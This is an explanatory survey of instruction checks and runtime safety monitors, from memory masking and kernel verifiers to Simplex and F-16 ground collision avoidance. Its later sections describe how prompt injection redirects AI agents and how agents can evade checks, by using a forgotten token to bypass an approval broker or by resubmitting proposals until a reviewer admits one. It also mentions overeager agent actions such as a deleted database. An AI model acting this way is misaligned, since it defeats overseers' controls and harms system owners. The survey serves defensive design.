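An instruction check decides whether a system may carry out an instruction before the system acts on it. It can accept the instruction, reject it, reduce a value in it to a safe one, or remove the part that breaks a rule. For example, if an operator instructs a pump limited to 1,200 revolutions per minute (rpm) to run at 1,500, the check can reject the instruction or reduce the speed to 1,200.

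Removing part of an instruction is risky because the rest may mean something else. Suppose a program tells a database to delete every booking whose status is "cancelled", and a check removes the condition because it contains an unfamiliar word. The remaining instruction is valid and deletes every booking. Removal can also produce the text it was meant to remove. For example, deleting "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat".

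Reducing a value causes similar trouble when later steps depend on it. If a check cuts a transfer into an account from $5,000 to $1,000 and then allows a $5,000 payment from it, the payment may overdraw the account. A check that alters instructions should therefore treat linked steps as a unit and report any change to the sender.

### Masking memory addresses

Checks on program code are the most developed kind, because code has exact rules. In the early 1990s some applications, such as the database POSTGRES, let users add their own modules, and an error in a module could corrupt the whole application. Giving each module its own hardware-protected memory would have prevented this, but would have made communication between modules much slower. On one workstation of the time, an ordinary call within a program took 0.1 microseconds, while exchanging one byte between two separately protected programs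 took about 205 microseconds.

Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, kept the modules in one shared memory and changed their code to isolate them. Each module gets a segment of memory in which all addresses begin with the same bits. Before any write whose destination is not known in advance, the compiler inserts two instructions that force the address into the module's segment. The first clears the address's leading bits, and the second sets them to those of the segment.

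In this invented example, the module owns every address that begins with 20 in hexadecimal notation:

| Step | Write inside the segment | Write outside the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Address the module asks for | 20001234 | 35001234 |
| After clearing the leading bits | 00001234 | 00001234 |
| After inserting the module's bits | 20001234 | 20001234 |

The legal address is unchanged. The illegal one now points into the module's own memory, so the module can damage only its own data. Wahbe and colleagues also built a version that compares the leading bits and stops the module if they are wrong. This version needs four instructions instead of two, but it identifies the faulty instruction, which helps programmers find the error.

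In either version, a module could jump straight to the write and skip the inserted instructions. Every such write therefore takes its address from a processor register that the rest of the module never changes, so the register holds an address inside the segment even after a jump.

When the application loads a module, a verifier checks that the module's code follows these rules. The compiler does not need to be trusted, because the verifier will reject its output if a mask is missing. The verifier also rejects some harmless modules, such as one that always writes to the right place without a mask, because it checks for the masking pattern and does not work out what the module would do.

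Masking slowed a set of test programs by about 4 per cent on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often modules call each other. Let c be the share of running time spent on calls between modules under hardware protection, r the time a call takes under masking as a fraction of the time it takes under hardware protection, d the share of time spent in untrusted code, and h the slowdown from masking. Compared with hardware protection, masking saves (1 − r)c − hd of the running time. If h is 4.3 per cent, r is a tenth and d is half, masking is faster when c is more than 2.4 per cent. Masking added 1.7 to 5.7 per cent to the running time of four POSTGRES queries, whereas hardware protection would have added an estimated 19 to 39 per cent.

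The faster version restricts writes and jumps but not reads, so it protects other modules' data from damage but does not keep it secret. Masking reads as well raised the average slowdown to about 22 per cent on one machine and 18 per cent on the other. Masking does not stop a module from asking the operating system to delete a file, so Wahbe and colleagues sent such requests through a trusted module that decides which to allow.

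### Native Client

Google's Native Client, a system for running fast compiled programs inside a web browser, applied the same idea to code from any website. It had to handle Intel's x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length, so the meaning of a sequence of bytes depends on where the processor starts reading. For example, the five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load a number into a register. But if a program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, which on Linux is a call to the operating system. A check that reads the program only from the beginning would miss that call.

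*Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) solved this with rules about layout. It divided the code into 32-byte blocks and allowed no instruction to cross a block boundary. Before jumping to a calculated address, the program must clear the address's last five bits, which rounds it down to the start of a block. The program also cannot change its own code while running.

A validator reads the code from the start and lists where each instruction begins. Yee and colleagues then prove that execution can never leave this list. There are only three ways to reach an instruction:

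- The processor continues from the previous instruction, in which case the next one is on the list because the validator read the code in the same order.
- The program jumps to a fixed address, which the validator has compared with the list.
- The program jumps to a calculated address. Masking sends it to the start of a block, and an instruction always begins there because none crosses a boundary.

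The validator has a list of every instruction that can run, so it can search that list for forbidden ones. These include direct calls to the operating system and changes to the hardware settings that confine the program's data. The ordinary "return" instruction is also forbidden, because it takes its destination from memory, and another part of the program could change that destination between the check and the jump.

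Nearly all ordinary programs use "return", so the validator refuses them whether or not they are dangerous. Developers therefore had to recompile their code with a modified compiler. This was often easy. For example, a video decoder of about 11,000 lines needed about 20 extra lines. The recompiled programs ran about 5 per cent slower on average, and the slowest ran about 12 or 13 per cent slower. Padding between blocks made one program more than half as large again.

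The validator contained fewer than 600 C statements, small enough to read in full, as Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended, but early tests with randomly altered programs still exposed critical defects in it. Some permitted instructions also made certain processors freeze until someone switched the power off and on, a fault that no proof about the code would have revealed. Yee and colleagues tightened the rules and placed a second sandbox around the first.

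### The eBPF verifier

Linux lets administrators load small programs into its kernel through a mechanism called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. A memory error in one of these programs could crash the machine, so the kernel's eBPF verifier checks each program before accepting it. The verifier tries to prove in advance that no bad address can occur, whereas masking corrects bad addresses while the program runs.

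According to the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first checks the program's structure for loops and for instructions that can never run. It then simulates the program along every possible path. For each register, it records whether the content is a number or a pointer to memory, and its possible range of values. For example, a byte read from a packet lies between 0 and 255, so multiplying it by 14 gives a value between 0 and 3,570. To save time, the verifier skips a path if it has already accepted the same instructions under conditions at least as general.

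A program that reads the thirteenth and fourteenth bytes of a network packet must first test whether the packet has at least 14 bytes, and skip the read if it is shorter. On the path where the test succeeds, the verifier records that the first 14 bytes are safe to read, and it accepts the program. Without the test, the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet on that network is longer than 14 bytes.

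The programmer can fix that by adding the test, but other refusals come more from the verifier's limits than from the program. The verifier tracks the range of each value and mostly ignores relations between values. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and y is 10 − x. Their sum is always 10, but the verifier uses only their separate ranges, so it calculates a sum between 0 and 20. If the program uses the sum as a position in a 16-byte buffer, the verifier refuses the program.

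*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes that developers had made because the verifier rejected safe programs. In 27 of them, the developers had to break up a program that exceeded the verifier's internal complexity limits. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives a tiny, correct program that adds one to a number and tests whether the result is odd. When the program is compiled without optimisation, the verifier rejects it for an invalid memory access. The error message identifies the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the problem lies earlier, so developers have to reconstruct it from a long log.

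One remedy is to have a program outside the kernel look for a proof when the verifier cannot establish a fact, as Sun (2025) suggested in the patch proposal *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. The kernel then only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding it. Sun reported that this allowed the kernel to accept 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of eBPF, replied that the accompanying collection held about 1,500 programs, many of which failed in similar ways, and asked what explained the difference between 512 and 1,500. If many of the 512 are near-duplicates, the 79 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how many kinds of refusal the method can fix.

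A proof checker is also one more trusted component. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs found while formalising checkers of this kind. Some could have let the kernel accept unsafe programs. Developers tend to notice when a checker wrongly rejects a program, but they may not notice a wrong acceptance until it does damage, as when CrowdStrike's faulty content validator passed an update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

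### Commands to industrial equipment

Many pumps, valves and controllers in factories use Modbus, a protocol from 1979. A Modbus message contains an operation, such as "read" or "write", the number of a register in the device, and sometimes a value. The basic protocol does not verify who sent the message, so a device may obey any well-formed command that reaches it. Operators can put a firewall in front of the device that compares each message with an allow-list. Here is an invented list for a chemical reactor:

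| Sender | Operation | Register | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recorder | Read | All | Not applicable |
| Operator's console | Write | Cooling pump speed | 600 to 1,200 rpm |
| Operator's console | Write | Drain valve | Open or closed |

The firewall blocks everything else, including any command from the data recorder. Allow-lists suit industrial networks because the same few machines tend to exchange the same few messages for years. But if engineers compile the list by recording a month of normal operation, the firewall may block commands that operators use only in an emergency.

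The list also permits the same commands whatever the state of the plant. Opening the drain valve is routine when the reactor is cold and unpressurised, but it could release scalding liquid when the reactor is hot and under pressure. Two permitted commands can also be dangerous together, such as one that slows the cooling pump and another that adds more of a chemical that gives off heat as it reacts.

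A stricter rule could allow the drain valve to open only while the pressure is below a set level. This rule depends on a working pressure sensor, just as MCAS depended on its angle-of-attack sensor. It also depends on when the check happens, because the pressure may rise after the check but before the valve opens.

Refusing a command can also be unsafe. If the reactor is overheating and the operator asks for 1,500 rpm, refusing the command leaves the pump at its old speed. Reducing the requested speed to 1,200 rpm gives the reactor as much cooling as the pump can safely provide, although the console must show the operator the actual speed. Engineers therefore have to choose a response for each command, and should be especially reluctant to block one that moves the plant towards a safer state.

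### The AI-planned Perseverance drives

NASA's Perseverance rover is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth. A radio signal takes over 12 minutes to reach it, which is too long for anyone to stop the rover when it is about to hit a rock. Human planners therefore study the terrain in advance and send a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude planned the routes for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars. According to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave Claude the images and slope data that human planners use. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a continuous path with waypoints. The engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the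 rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before transmitting anything. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says Claude wrote the commands, while JPL says Claude contributed the waypoints. In either case, engineers had to check the model's output before it could reach the rover.

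JPL says it used the digital twin to make sure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. That is a narrower aim than showing that the route was safe. A simulated rover can reveal a command that the software would mishandle, but not a hidden patch of soft sand unless the simulation includes it. The rover also compared possible paths as it drove, which gave it some protection.

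JPL does not report how many problems the check found, so its account shows that such a check is practical but not how much it contributed. Two successful drives are also very few. By the 95 per cent convention for failure-free testing, they rule out only a failure rate above 78 per cent per drive. The stronger argument for the arrangement is that the engineers already used and understood the simulator and had time to run it before each drive.

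### Prompt injection

Code and industrial messages have a fixed format, so a check can distinguish an operation from the data it applies to. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, with no enforced separation between instructions and data. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow the labels, but this doesn't guarantee that it will.

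Prompt injection uses text to make a model follow instructions that its user or operator did not intend. The most troublesome form puts the text in material that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a document. The Cowork theft worked this way. The instructions can also come through the user, as in Anthropic's test with the tricked employee.

Checking the source of the text offers limited protection. Anthropic points out that a connector to GitHub may pass every malware check and still deliver a file in which somebody has planted instructions. A remote service can also change after the customer has approved it. If planted text reaches an agent's long-term memory, it returns in every later session.

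### Filters and trained resistance

Most defences try to recognise malicious text or make the model less likely to obey it. Anthropic trains its models to resist such text, and in Claude Code and Cowork it can also inspect the results of tool calls before the model receives them. A small, fast model can do the inspection. Anthropic inspects the text live, although this adds a delay, because an attack may appear in a log only as a successful request that the agent had permission to make.

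Developers publish figures on how well their models resist attacks in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and about 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

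The increase is roughly what repetition alone would produce. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 9.5 per cent of the time. A chance of 0.057 per cent, which rounds to 0.1, would give 5.5 per cent. The figures therefore do not suggest that the model's resistance breaks down under repeated attack. But an attacker who can send an agent 100 emails would have about a one in 18 chance of success, and sending emails costs almost nothing. The single-attempt figure therefore understates the risk to any agent that reads messages from strangers.

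Checks on the agent's actions miss some cases too. Claude Code's auto mode, which approves the safer actions on the user's behalf, catches about 83 per cent of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours before they take effect. Anthropic says this kind of protection can never be complete and has to work alongside limits on what the agent can reach.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach accepts that a model may believe whatever it reads, and arranges the system so that this matters less. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send some meeting minutes to the address in Bob's latest email:

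1. A first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address and sends the minutes to it.
2. An ordinary interpreter, which is conventional software and not a model, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs the address, a second model reads the email and returns it. This model cannot use any tools.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. Before it sends the minutes, it checks that record against a security policy.

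If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files and the second model cannot add one. The email can still supply a false address, but the interpreter records that the address came from an email, so the policy can require the user to confirm it. The Native Client validator similarly relied on controlling where execution could go rather than trying to recognise malicious programs.

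CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, with security guarantees that follow from its design. An undefended system completed 84 per cent, so users of CaMeL would lose about one in 12 of the tasks they could otherwise have done. Some loss is unavoidable, because people sometimes want an agent to take instructions from what it reads. For example, an agent can't "do everything on the list that my manager sent" if CaMeL prevents the list from determining its actions.

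The guarantee covers which actions the system takes and where data may go, but not whether the text is accurate, so a malicious email can still cause the second model to write a false summary. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a policy that requires too many confirmations from the user will produce the approval fatigue that Claude Code's users experienced.

The results for CaMeL and Claude Opus 4.7 come from different benchmarks and measure different things, so they do not show which approach is safer overall, but they do suggest where each is suitable. For an agent that makes payments or handles confidential files, CaMeL's guarantee seems worth losing one task in 12. An agent that only summarises public web pages gains much less from CaMeL because it can take few harmful actions.

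### Panels that review AI-proposed changes

An agent that manages a company's cloud systems can make a harmful change without an attacker's involvement. For instance, it may try to fix a connection fault by opening a database to the whole internet. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to change the firewall, so neither a format check nor a permission check will stop it, and somebody has to judge whether the change makes sense.

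*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes having a panel of AI models check an agent's changes before they run. The agent submits each change with the evidence for it. Between two and seven models review the change, depending on how much harm it could do. The reviewers come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read data but cannot change anything, and some can veto a dangerous change. A separate gate carries out the change only after verifying the reviewers' signed votes.

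He and Yu built a prototype and tested it on invented scenarios, some of them modelled on public incidents. The main results cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, each reviewed five times:

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, reviewing its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of identical models | 21.0% | 6.8% |
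| Panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of identical models did no better than a single model reviewing its own work, although the comparison is imperfect because that panel used a small, fast model. The reviewers' roles also mattered, and when they had only generic instructions, the panel approved 14.8 per cent of unsafe changes. Reviewers from different companies can still miss the same problems, and in a simulation where all of them failed together, the share of unsafe changes approved rose to 8.4 per cent.

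The 0.3 per cent rate means about two wrong approvals in 600 reviews. Those reviews covered only 120 different unsafe changes. He and Yu wrote the templates for all of them and decided which changes counted as unsafe. The rate for an unfamiliar kind of mistake could be much higher, especially if an agent can keep resubmitting a change until the panel approves it. The reviewers read text that an attacker may have influenced, so they are open to prompt injection themselves.

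False refusals would be the more visible problem. A company with 1,000 safe changes a day would have about 31 refused. That may still be better than having people review everything, but He and Yu did not test human reviewers. They only assumed that a person would typically take 12 minutes, compared with 1.5 to 4 seconds for the panel.

### From approval to execution

Even a correct approval can be out of date by the time the system acts on it. On the Therac-25, the technician's quick edit made an earlier beam setting wrong. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this with a signed certificate for each approved change. The certificate covers only that exact change, refers to the evidence behind it, and expires after a set time. The agent holds no credentials. A separate program, the broker, makes the change after checking that the certificate is valid, that it has not been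 revoked, and that the system has not changed too much since the approval. If the broker cannot get up-to-date revocation information, it refuses high-risk changes.

He and Yu ran 500 proposed changes through a prototype five times, for 2,500 attempts. Everything ran on one workstation, with simulated cloud services and recorded or synthetic evidence. The test can show that the steps work together and how long they take, but not how many accidents they would prevent in a working company.

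The design also assumes that the company's systems accept changes only from the broker. An agent that finds an old token, as the one at PocketOS did, can bypass the broker, so the certificate means little until an operator has removed every other route to those systems. The broker will also accept false evidence if a compromised but authorised source has signed it.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on defining what an approval covers. Under its rules, approval to pay a supplier $500 cannot be used to pay $5,000, or to pay $500 a second time. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence can never count in favour of an action. Most of the work is a specification, but Wu and colleagues implemented one small example, a financial transfer. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval, and exactly one succeeded. This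 is good evidence that the program prevents accidental double payments, but they say explicitly that it does not establish readiness for real use.

### Checking industrial advice

An AI adviser in a chemical plant may diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. For example, it might recognise that a reactor has lost cooling but suggest a remedy that relies on a faulty flow meter or comes too late to prevent overheating. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

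The adviser must answer with a structured record that includes the proposed action, the evidence and the checks already made. Conventional software, not another language model, then applies five tests in order. The record must be complete, the evidence must be valid, and the adviser must understand the hazard well enough to justify the action. The action must be within the adviser's authority and follow the plant's procedures, and a simulation or set of rules must show that its physical consequences are acceptable. Waiting, verifying a reading or calling a supervisor can be a correct answer.

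An action that fails any of the five gets no score. This prevents an average from hiding a dangerous failure. With the weights that Misra and colleagues use to rank acceptable actions, an action with perfect marks for everything except its physical consequences would otherwise score 0.70 out of 1, and might rank above a safe but clumsy alternative.

The first release, in August 2026, covers a cooled reactor and a distillation column. In one of the column cases, the adviser lacks the authority to act and has to refer the decision to someone else. Misra and colleagues wrote the plant rules for both processes themselves and have not yet published results for any AI model. They plan to try the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a whole chemical plant with many interacting parts. Plant owners can already use the design to write their own test cases, but it does not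 yet show how often existing AI advisers recommend something dangerous.

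## Runtime monitors with a trusted fallback

A runtime monitor watches a running system and steps in when the system is about to break a safety condition. A car or an aircraft keeps moving after a monitor refuses a command, so it needs a replacement command, whereas a database can keep its data unchanged. The monitor therefore often hands control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have checked more thoroughly than the main one. Unlike a fixed speed cap, a monitor can allow full speed on an empty road and refuse it near an obstacle.

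### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, began as a way to change software in plants that had to keep running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager blocked a proven improvement because the last edit to the control code had halted production. Running the software on three computers and taking the majority result did not solve the problem. The program on two of the computers would always outvote the one on the third, even if the two were running a faulty program or the third an improved one.

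Simplex has three parts. The main controller is untrusted because it may be new, complex and full of errors. The fallback controller is trusted and does only what safety requires. The monitor, also trusted, compares the state of the equipment with a set of limits and switches to the fallback while recovery is still possible.

In the 1995 design, the main controller could communicate with the rest of the plant only through the trusted part. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited visitors to rewrite the controller while it ran. Visitors could insert any bug they liked, and control never became worse than the fallback's. A second prototype used three computers, two of which checked whether the third was keeping the equipment within its limits. If they judged it was not, another computer took over within twice the longest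 sampling period, for example within 40 milliseconds for a 20-millisecond period.

Sha's later paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. A small verified program lets the fast one reorder the list but not add, remove or change items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

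Steering commands are harder to check than sorted lists, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore requires the monitor to establish only that the fallback could still recover if the equipment carried out the command.

The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

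### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can take over and keep the system within its limits from then on. It is smaller than the set of states that are currently safe. A car heading for a wall at full speed from one metre away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which share its title, use this comparison to explain why the monitor must switch to the fallback at the edge of the recoverable region and not at the safety limit.

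To calculate the region, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the system is from its target state and always falls while the fallback is in control. The states where this number is below some value form a region that the system cannot leave under the fallback. Engineers choose the largest such region that lies entirely within the safety limits. In Sha's method it is an ellipsoid, which rarely fills all the recoverable space, so the monitor takes control from the main controller earlier than it needs to. For a chemical process that nobody can model precisely, engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

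When a command could do damage that can't be undone, the monitor has to act before the command runs. PocketOS lost its database to one request, and a monitor that checked only the state of the database afterwards would have had no fallback to use.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds, during which the car holds its speed. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 43.3 metres to stop.

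The monitor must switch to the fallback before the gap shrinks to 43.3 metres, because the main controller can act between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the main controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². By the next check, the car may have travelled another 2.0 metres and reached 20.3 m/s, from which the fallback needs 44.5 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the gap is below 46.5 metres. If it checked only once a second, the car could travel 21.5 metres and reach 23 m/s between checks, so the monitor would have to switch at 77 metres. The fallback would then take over much earlier than it usually needed to, and passengers would find the car braking for obstacles that were still far away.

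These figures assume that the brakes perform as expected. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, a vehicle whose fallback takes over at 43.3 metres still hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s, or about 26 miles per hour, even though the monitor and fallback both work as designed.

### Safety filters

A safety filter passes on the main controller's commands, changing them only as much as needed to keep the system safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, which gives the system's safety margin as a single number, positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink, in proportion to how much of it remains. If h is the margin and k is a constant the engineer chooses, the rate of change of h must be at least −k × h. The maximum rate of shrinking approaches zero as the margin does, so the margin never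 becomes negative.

In the braking example, the margin is the gap minus the stopping distance. At a steady 20 m/s, it shrinks by 20 metres every second. Each 1 m/s² of braking slows that by about 3.8 metres per second, because the stopping distance falls with the speed. With k set to 1 per second, and if commands take effect immediately, the filter behaves as follows:

| Gap | Margin | What the filter permits at 20 m/s |
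|---|---|---|
| 73.3 m | 30 m | Acceleration of up to 2.6 m/s² |
| 63.3 m | 20 m | Steady speed or any braking |
| 53.3 m | 10 m | Braking at 2.6 m/s² or harder |
| 43.3 m | 0 m | Braking at 5.2 m/s² or harder |

If the main controller commands a steady speed at a gap of 53.3 metres, the filter substitutes braking at 2.6 m/s², the smallest change that satisfies the condition. It intervenes earlier and more gently than the switching monitor, which would do nothing until the gap fell to 46.5 metres and then brake at 6 m/s². A larger k would make the filter intervene later.

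*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives several drawbacks of filters as reasons for preferring Simplex on small computers. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn the filter on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and brakes. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period, and for some systems nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time. With limited brakes or conflicting constraints, there may be no permitted command. Blending the two controllers' commands avoids abrupt changes, but if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the commands can cancel out and send the vehicle straight ahead.

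### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The clearest evidence from use comes from the F-16 fighter, where the untrusted controller is the pilot. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and pilots can become disoriented or fixate on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to take over in such cases.

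Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it works:

1. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began after a short delay. The recovery consists of a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb.
2. It scans a stored terrain map around that path and takes the highest ground at each distance.
3. It compares the path with this profile, allowing for uncertainty in both.
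4. At the last moment at which the recovery would still clear the ground, the autopilot carries it out. The pilot then gets control back.

The system thus tests whether recovery is still possible, as a Simplex monitor does. It needs no extra sensors.

Its designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a sudden 5-g pull can itself cause an accident, and pilots will not use a system that keeps disrupting their flying. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of earlier systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*,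 report the same problem in light aircraft, whose pilots often ignore or switch off such systems. Under the existing definition they use, a nuisance alert is an inappropriate or unnecessary alert from a system that is working correctly.

The system avoids nuisances by waiting, and a strong recovery lets it wait longer. The radius of a pull-up is roughly v²/(g(n − 1)), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load in g. At the same speed, a 2-g pull-up has four times the radius of a 5-g one, so it must start much earlier. Autopilots in civil aircraft generally stay below 2 g. But LeClair and colleagues found in flight tests that a gentle recovery may be enough if the system can choose among several escape paths, such as turning away from a ridge instead of climbing over it.

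Skoog's team measured performance by available reaction time, the number of seconds between the start of a recovery and the moment when starting it would be too late. They simulated every run before flying it, began with a margin of at least four seconds, and lowered that minimum in steps to 1.5 seconds. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. By the 3/n rule, that supports a claim of fewer than one failure in about 560 recoveries, if the tests resembled real emergencies. That failure rate would be poor for a flight-control computer, but it is good for a system that acts only when the aircraft is about to crash.

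The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Air Force Magazine reported that the system had saved two pilots within four months. It pulled the first out of a steep strafing attack just before impact. In a later case that Shapiro describes, a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor could only call for a recovery over the radio. With less than four seconds left before impact, the system rolled the aircraft upright and made it climb.

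By May 2016 the Air Force had counted four saves. Later, undated pages give higher totals. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The system is still in service, and the Air Force is expanding and upgrading it, according to its article *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

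Individual saves such as the student's are convincing, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered in time. The totals are less informative without the number of unnecessary recoveries and of crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but the page gives no count of crashes before and after installation.

The F-16's record also does not carry over to other aircraft. LeClair and colleagues fitted an experimental version of the system to a light aircraft and flew it 53 times, for a total of 61.3 hours. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisances, but the tests revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

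### Replacing the main controller

If safety depends on the monitor and the fallback, an operator should be able to replace the main controller without repeating the safety argument. This is much of Simplex's appeal for machine learning, because developers retrain a model much more often than anyone can recertify a whole vehicle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a layer of this kind around the large AI models that developers now build into vehicles and robots.

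The claim has four premises:

- The main controller has no way to act except through the monitor.
- The monitor's sensors give it enough information.
- The fallback can recover from every state in which it may receive control.
- The check itself is sound.

An undocumented connection to the brakes would make the first premise false, as the forgotten token did at PocketOS. A shortcut in the monitor can do the same. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that skips the check whenever the main controller reports high confidence. Under that rule, the monitor would never check a controller that always reports high confidence.

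The third premise can fail during operation, because engineers calculate the recoverable region for undamaged equipment. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out that damage may change how a machine responds and make the calculated region wrong. Their design estimates how far the machine's behaviour has departed from the model and switches to a more robust fallback when the difference is too large. They still assume that sensors and actuators never fail and that the monitor and fallback contain no software faults, so their guarantee would not cover an error like the miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft.

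### Repeated proposals

The fourth premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a modern planner often proposes many actions and carries out the first one the checker admits. Suppose the checker examines each proposal separately and admits 5 per cent of unsafe ones. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of k proposals is 1 − 0.95^k, which Wan and colleagues calculate to be 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50.

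A planner that keeps trying can cause this without being malicious. If the checker's errors are not independent, the probability that it admits at least one of the 10 proposals may be lower or higher. That probability is 0.05 if the checker makes the same mistake on all 10, and 0.50 if its mistakes never coincide.

Even at the 0.3 per cent error rate of He and Yu's AI panel, 50 independent attempts would give about a 14 per cent chance of at least one wrong approval. Before relying on a checker's error rate, an operator should therefore find out how many attempts the main controller gets, counting each reworded proposal as another attempt.

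Limiting how many proposals the main controller can make helps, but the safety argument then depends on that controller again. Replacing a planner that makes two proposals with one that makes 50 makes the system less safe, even if the monitor doesn't change.

### Certifying a set of actions

In Wan and colleagues' solution, the monitor works out the whole set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. The relevant error is then the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. If it contains none, every proposal that passes will be safe, however many the planner makes. They prove that controlling this error is necessary and sufficient for a bound on unsafe admissions that holds for every possible planner, including one that knows the monitor's mistakes and tries to exploit them.

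In the braking example, suppose the radar shows that the gap is between 50 and 56 metres. The monitor has to use the lower figure, at which the barrier condition requires braking at 3.5 m/s² or harder. The permitted set is therefore every braking command from 3.5 to 6 m/s², and the monitor can test any number of proposals against it without adding to the risk. A better radar that put the gap between 53 and 54 metres would give the main controller more freedom, because the set would then also include braking at 2.7 m/s².

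The probability of breaking the safety limit during a journey is at most the sum of three probabilities: that the true state is ever outside the range the monitor accounts for, that the monitor miscalculates the set at any step, and that the original design argument was wrong. If the calculation is exact and uses no random sampling, the second is zero. If the other two are 1 in 10,000 each, the total is at most 1 in 5,000, whichever planner the operator installs.

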